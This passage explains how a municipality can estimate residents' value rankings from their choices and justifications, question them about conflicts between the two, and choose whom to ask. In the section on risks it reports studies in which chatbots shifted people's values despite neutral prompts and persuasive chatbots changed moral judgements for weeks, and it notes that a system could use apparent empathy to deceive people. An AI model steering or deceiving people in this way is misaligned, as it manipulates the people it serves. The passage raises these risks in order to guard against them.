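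The variant's extra caution can prevent it from taking a useful step, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate with a simulated kitchen. One source indicates a strong preference for cake, the other indicates a strong preference for toast, and both indicate a mild preference for pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. The original method makes dough and then stops, which keeps both cake and toast possible. The variant leaves the flour alone in case both strong preferences are wrong and the person wants pasta. Neither response is always right, and the researchers tested the methods only in this small simulation.

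A cautious combination also keeps any mistake that the two sources share, such as one that comes from invented reasons.

### Reporting what stays unresolved

The most informative report gives a probability for each disputed pair of values. In the landscape and cost example, better reading of the text changed which value ranked higher, but the probability moved only from 0.43 to 0.57. That change looks dramatic only if the analyst has to name a winner. A council should treat both figures as close to a coin toss.

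Reporting only the more likely ranking for each resident also distorts totals. If 1,000 residents each had a 0.43 probability of ranking landscape above cost, the report would suggest that nobody does. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected total of 430.

The analyst should recalculate these probabilities with other plausible noise parameters and report the range. If a pair's probability stays above 0.9 throughout, the exact choice of parameters has little effect on the conclusion. If it crosses 0.5, the data are not enough to determine the order.

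A partial order is easier to read than a table of probabilities. It ranks one value above another only when the probability of that ranking is high enough, for instance at least 0.9, and leaves other pairs uncompared rather than tied. The analyst should check chains of comparisons, because uncertainty can accumulate along them. If cost ranks above landscape with probability 0.9, and landscape above leadership with probability 0.9, the probability that cost ranks above leadership could be as low as 0.8.

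A council that needs a town-wide ranking can still get one by repeatedly drawing a complete ranking for each resident from the posterior, combining each round of draws into a town-wide ranking, and reporting how often the result changes.

When an analyst has no defensible estimate of how often people mention the values they hold, or of how closely their points follow those values, it is better to report the results from each source separately. Invented noise parameters would make the probabilities look more precise than they are. For the example participant, cooperation ranks above self-determination based on the choices but below it based on the justifications.

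The analyst can still report the pairs that neither source reverses. For this participant they form two separate chains:

- landscape ≻ leadership ≻ self-determination
- cost ≻ cooperation

This partial order does not rank values in one chain against values in the other. The order within each chain comes entirely from the choices, because the justifications tie those values. The value-option matrix made it impossible for cooperation to rank above cost, so the second chain is weak evidence about the participant's values. The first chain is more informative, since a different division of points could have put leadership above landscape or below self-determination.

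## Asking participants about the conflict

The example participant never mentioned cooperation. No model can determine whether they don't care about it or thought it too obvious to write down, but the participant could probably explain. Researchers use the term "disambiguation" for settling a conflict by asking the person about it. Liscio and colleagues propose that AI agents ask such questions during a consultation, while people can still correct the estimates.

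### Five questions in order

The analyst may have caused the conflict, so the questions begin with the analyst's own assumptions:

1. Did we read your text correctly? If not, the analyst corrects the label.
2. Is this value really linked to this option for you? The answer can remove a link from the person's value-option matrix or add one, which the priority rules could not do.
3. Did you leave a reason out? The answer can add a value the person didn't mention, or reveal one that is missing from the list.
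4. Did something prevent you from choosing by this value? A "yes" suggests a value-action gap or a poor set of options.
5. Do you want to change the choice, the justification or neither? The answer settles which version the council should count.

After each answer, the analyst recalculates both rankings and asks the next question only if the rankings still conflict. If the analyst invited people to revise their answers straight away, someone might change a sound choice to match a label the classifier got wrong.

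Asking participants about a conflict does not test whether they invented their stated reason, even when they answer honestly. People in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they had not made, so someone who invented a reason may also confirm it. Their confirmation shows what they meant by the justification, but not that the reason led to the choice.

### The solar-panel case

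The citizen in the solar-panel example supports a subsidy linked to sustainability but writes only about saving money. Suppose the citizen wrote "Our energy bills have to come down" and gave this subsidy all their points, and the list of values contains only sustainability and economic efficiency. Sustainability then ranks first based on the choice but second based on the text, so the Kemeny distance between the two rankings is 2. Each row below shows what one possible answer about this conflict would change.

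| Question about | Citizen's answer | Correction | First in the choices | First in the text | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | "I meant that we should use less energy." | Change the label to sustainability | Sustainability | Sustainability | 0 |
| The link | "It saves money. I doubt it does much for the climate." | Link the subsidy to efficiency instead | Efficiency | Efficiency | 0 |
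| The link | "It does both." | Add a link to efficiency | Tie | Efficiency | 1 |
| Missing reasons | "The climate too, but that seemed obvious." | Add a sustainability label | Sustainability | Tie | 1 |
| Obstacles | "Another subsidy would save me more, but I'd have to pay up front." | None, but record the obstacle | Sustainability | Efficiency | 2 |

The question about the link between the subsidy and saving money seems most likely to resolve this conflict. The original matrix has no such link, although a subsidy makes solar panels cheaper.

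If the citizen could not afford to use the other subsidy, the distance stays at 2, but the analyst now knows the reason for it. The citizen may reasonably decide to change neither answer. A council that learned of the obstacle could remove it, for instance by paying the other subsidy in advance.

For the example participant, the reversal between cooperation and self-determination depends on whether the market and becoming a national supplier have anything to do with cooperation. The reversal disappears if the participant says that neither does, because cooperation then loses 50 points and ties with self-determination at 30. It also disappears if they say that the market option does involve cooperation and that this was one of their reasons, because the two values then tie in the justifications.

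### The Delft strategy for choosing whom to ask

A municipality may not be able to question all 876 residents who wrote something, and many would not reply. Liscio and colleagues therefore adapt active learning, a way of training a classifier with fewer labelled examples. An algorithm picks the texts from which the classifier should learn most, and someone who knows the right labels, called the oracle, supplies them.

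A common way to pick is uncertainty sampling, which selects the texts whose labels the classifier is least sure about. Researchers often measure this with entropy. If the classifier gives a value probability *p* of being in a text, the entropy for that value is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.29 when *p* is 0.95, and 0 when the classifier is certain. A system using uncertainty sampling would therefore ask participants about a text with an even chance of expressing leadership before one that almost certainly does.

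The Delft strategy selects people instead of texts:

1. Train the classifier on the texts that already have labels.
2. Use it to label everyone else's texts.
3. Estimate each person's choice-based and justification-based rankings.
4. Ask the people with the largest distance between the two to correct the labels on everything they wrote.
5. Add their texts to the training set and repeat.

Liscio and colleagues reasoned that the largest conflicts might reveal the largest mistakes, so correcting them first should quickly improve the estimates for everybody.

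### Testing the strategy

Liscio and colleagues simulated this process with the Súdwest-Fryslân data. They used tenfold cross-validation, repeating the test ten times and holding out a different tenth of the data for evaluation each time. In each repetition, they started with labels for 10% of the available participants and added 39 more participants (5%) in each of five rounds, so the classifier was trained on about 35% by the end.

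They compared three ways of choosing what to label next:

- the 39 participants with the largest distances;
- 39 participants at random;
- the 145 texts about which the classifier was least certain, whoever wrote them.

The Delft strategy had no significant advantage over the other two. With all three, the classifier came close to its full accuracy, a micro F1 of 0.64, after training on roughly 30% of the texts. The estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. At about 15% of the texts, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the two methods that selected people, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

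Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. The accuracy of the rankings depended mainly on how many texts the classifier labelled correctly, and all three methods improved the classifier about equally on such a small dataset. The distance between the rankings may also be a poor guide to which residents are most informative, since the average resident already had a distance of 8.0.

The strategy also kept choosing people who had written little, because this measure can count silence as conflict. These people had few labels to correct, so each round gave the classifier fewer new texts than random selection did.

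#### What the simulation left out

The experiment used stored labels instead of questioning residents. Whenever the strategy selected a person, the computer retrieved the labels that the four annotators had given that person's texts years earlier. The experiment therefore tested which stored labels to use first, not whether residents would reply, whether they would agree with the annotators, or whether a conversation would change their minds. It also covered only the question about whether the text had been read correctly, and left out those about links, missing reasons, obstacles and revisions.

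The scoring also left out the main reason to ask about an individual conflict, which is the direct improvement for the person who makes the correction. Liscio and colleagues measured rankings only for people in the evaluation set, whom the strategy could never select, so a correction counted only if it helped the classifier with other people's texts.

They also scored each ranking by its distance from the ranking that a classifier trained on all the data would produce, and that ranking includes the classifier's mistakes. The result is therefore a good reason not to select people by distance alone, but it is weak evidence about whether asking them works.

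### Matching the choice of people to the purpose

The best people to ask depend on what the municipality wants to improve:

| Purpose | Whom to ask first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A better classifier | People whose texts it is unsure about, or whose texts differ most from those it has learned from | The labels may not affect anyone's ranking |
| A better ranking for one person | People for whom a plausible answer would reverse a pair or break a tie | The answers may not help with anyone else |
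| Fair coverage of a minority | People whose reasons, language or choices are rare in the labelled data | Some unusual texts are careless, not distinctive |
| An estimate of how common each cause of conflict is | A random sample | Many of those asked will have no conflict |

To improve individual rankings, the analyst can choose whom to ask by recalculating each person's ranking for every answer they might give. The example participant would be a good choice, because changing the label on one sentence, about who should take charge, can move their combined ranking by 11 points. Asking someone with a larger distance would be less useful if their ranking would stay the same whatever they said. Liscio and colleagues suggest two simpler criteria for future tests: asking the people with the most ties, or asking those whose choices differ most from the average.

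A classifier learns mostly from common views, so minority views need separate attention. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) therefore choose who labels each text as well as which texts to label. One of their methods picks the available annotator whose past labels differ most from the others'.

In one dataset, 172 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The researchers measured the mismatch between the model's predictions and people's labels, where 0 is a perfect match. Selecting unusual annotators instead of random ones reduced the mismatch from 0.453 to 0.370 for the tenth of annotators whose labels the model predicted worst. But it raised the mismatch with all annotators' combined labels from 0.100 to 0.142, so representing the minority better made the model less accurate about the whole group. The approach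 also needs a large and diverse pool of annotators.

A consultation can't copy this method exactly, because only the writer knows what a text was meant to say. It can still reserve some questions for people with rare reasons or people who write in Frisian. Liscio and colleagues warn that their strategy may pick outliers who represent nobody else. A municipality can reduce this risk by also asking a random sample.

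### Whether conversations help people reflect

In their 2023 framework for value inference, Liscio and colleagues argue that people are often unaware of their value preferences and need help to reflect on them. They imagine Amber, a participant in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules. Her estimated values differ noticeably from the whole group's, so her AI agent looks for the reason. The list of values may lack one she holds, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the group. The agent shows her the values it found in her arguments and asks why she voted for a particular proposal. That question is easier to answer than a general one about what she values.

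The concrete questions are a good idea, but an agent that asks them whenever people differ from the majority will make minorities explain themselves more often than everyone else. Asking when a person's own choices conflict with the reasons they give is fairer.

Most evidence on how people respond to such a conflict comes from experiments with lotteries. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people which of their hypothetical choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People who broke a rule they had endorsed could change the choice, give up the rule, do both or do neither, and many changed the choice.

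Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed this experiment in *Reconsidering mistakes*. As a control, Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered the opposite of each rule. If people change their choices only because someone points out a conflict, they should do so equally often for a rule and its opposite. Bayle and colleagues found a robust difference for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that the presence of an irrelevant option should not affect the choice between two others. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed that result, with smaller effects.

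*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which participants often kept choices that broke rules of logical consistency, and considered those choices reasonable. A resident can support the market and value self-determination without breaking any such rule, so people running a consultation should expect participants to have good reasons for leaving some conflicts as they are.

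#### Interviews by language models

Language models make it cheap to question thousands of people, but longer or more adaptive interviews are not necessarily more informative. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, 26 participants answered both follow-up questions tailored to them and four fixed ones. A model predicted 40.2% of their decisions in dilemmas when given their answers to the tailored questions and 39.4% when given their answers to the fixed ones, not a significant difference.

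The researchers also had a language model examine the interviews to find out why the predictions were wrong. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. People had talked about their fears, principles and relationships, but rarely about how they would settle a particular trade-off. The paper recommends short questions that closely resemble the decision and ask about past behaviour instead of ideals. The five diagnostic questions fit part of this advice, because each concerns a choice the person has just made.

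Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested something similar to asking participants whether their text had been read correctly. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, a chatbot asked people either to confirm how it had categorised their answers or to elaborate. The chatbot categorised answers moderately well, and its questions produced more detailed and informative responses, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less. They also tended to accept wrong categories. A more accurate model would offer fewer wrong categories, but people might still accept the ones it did offer.

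### The risks of asking

#### Suggestion

A chatbot can influence people's values even when it is prompted to stay neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice about three real dilemmas and fill in part of a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' prompt named no values and included an instruction not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma.

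People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI. People's opinions of the model did not predict how much their values had shifted, so a municipality could not detect the shift by asking whether the chatbot seemed fair. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect.

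Participants' advice also reused words and ideas from their own conversation. If a resident rewrites a justification after talking to a chatbot, the new text may partly reflect what the chatbot emphasised. The analyst should keep the original and ask the resident to confirm any change once the conversation's influence has had time to fade.

Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and co-authors in which participants chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. Chatbots designed to change participants' moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral ones had no effect. Participants found both kinds similarly likeable and convincing. A council with a preferred policy should therefore share control of the chatbot's instructions and publish them.

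Asking people for their reasons before showing them any value names also reduces suggestion. The workshops in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) move from what happened to why it mattered to what was at stake, and deliberately provide no list of values. A consultation needs a fixed list to compare people's rankings, but it can show the list after the open question. To measure how readily people accept a suggested label, the analyst can show the classifier's label to a random half of participants and have the other half choose labels without seeing it.

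#### Pressure to appear consistent

People who learn that their answers conflict may change one just to look reasonable. Their two rankings would then agree, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the estimate had become more accurate. The interviewer should avoid words such as "inconsistent", present all possible responses as equally acceptable, and not ask again if the person changes nothing.

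#### Dropout

Each extra question gives participants another chance to drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people to a voice interview, a text interview, or a choice between the two. Dropout was concentrated among those assigned to voice. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who took a shorter survey with an AI interviewer later rated the experience more highly, but only 24 people answered the follow-up.

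A consultation should let people type their answers and tell them in advance how many questions to expect. If they leave early, it should keep the answers they have given. The analyst should compare the original choices of people who finished with those of people who didn't, to see whether one side of the debate was more likely to leave.

#### Privacy

To ask participants about a conflict, the municipality has to know which answers are theirs. If it asks in the same session, it doesn't need to store names or email addresses with people's estimated values. If it has to ask later, it can give participants a private code for returning to their answers.

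A friendly interviewer may also lead residents to reveal more than the decision requires, such as their debts or a dispute with a neighbour. After Yun and colleagues' chatbot study, 13 of 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and the researchers warn that a system could use apparent empathy to deceive people. The interviewer should ask only about the policy options and let people skip any question. The 2023 framework also calls for participants to consent to the inference itself and have a way to dispute the results. Letting them delete their estimated ranking would partly meet the second requirement.

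#### Wording

These versions of the five questions, applied to the solar-panel subsidy, reduce suggestion and pressure:

| Question about | Wording to avoid | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The text | "You care most about saving money, right?" | "Which of these, if any, does your text express?" (list in random order, with "something else" and "none of these") |
| The link | "This subsidy helps the climate. Did that matter to you?" | "What, if anything, do you expect this subsidy to change?" |
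| Missing reasons | "Did you forget about sustainability?" | "Did anything else affect your choice, or is your answer complete?" |
| Obstacles | "Why didn't you act on your values?" | "Would you have preferred another option if your circumstances had been different?" |
| Revision | "Your answers conflict. Would you like to correct them?" | "Here are your points and your text. You can change either, both or neither." |

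The interviewer should start with open questions and name a value only if the answers leave the conflict unresolved. Wording the questions the same way for everyone makes the answers easier to compare than when a language model writes new questions for each person.

### When to stop asking

In their 2023 framework, Liscio and colleagues describe deciding when to stop as an open research problem. They compare the stopping point to saturation in interview research, when further interviews add little. They suggest considering whether participants have approved the results, how much time and effort the process takes, and whether the estimates are still changing.

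For one person, a practical rule is to discuss only the disputed pair that matters most to the decision, ask each of the five questions at most once, and stop as soon as one of these things happens:

- the two rankings no longer put the pair in opposite orders;
- no remaining answer could change the ranking;
- the person says that both the choice and the justification are right;
- the person skips a question or asks to stop.

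Barari and colleagues set a stricter limit of one follow-up per survey question, because earlier research had linked too many follow-ups to lower response rates. If a consultation has room for only one question, it should be the one whose answer is most likely to change the ranking. For the solar-panel citizen, the best question is probably what they expect the subsidy to change.

Across the whole consultation, the analyst can question people in small rounds and recalculate the town's results after each one. If two rounds in a row change the results by less than they would vary between random samples of residents, further questions are unlikely to affect the council's decision. The municipality should set a maximum number of rounds in advance, so that nobody can keep asking until the results favour a particular policy. When the questioning ends, the municipality should report any remaining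 conflicts as unresolved, separately from those that participants explained and chose to keep.
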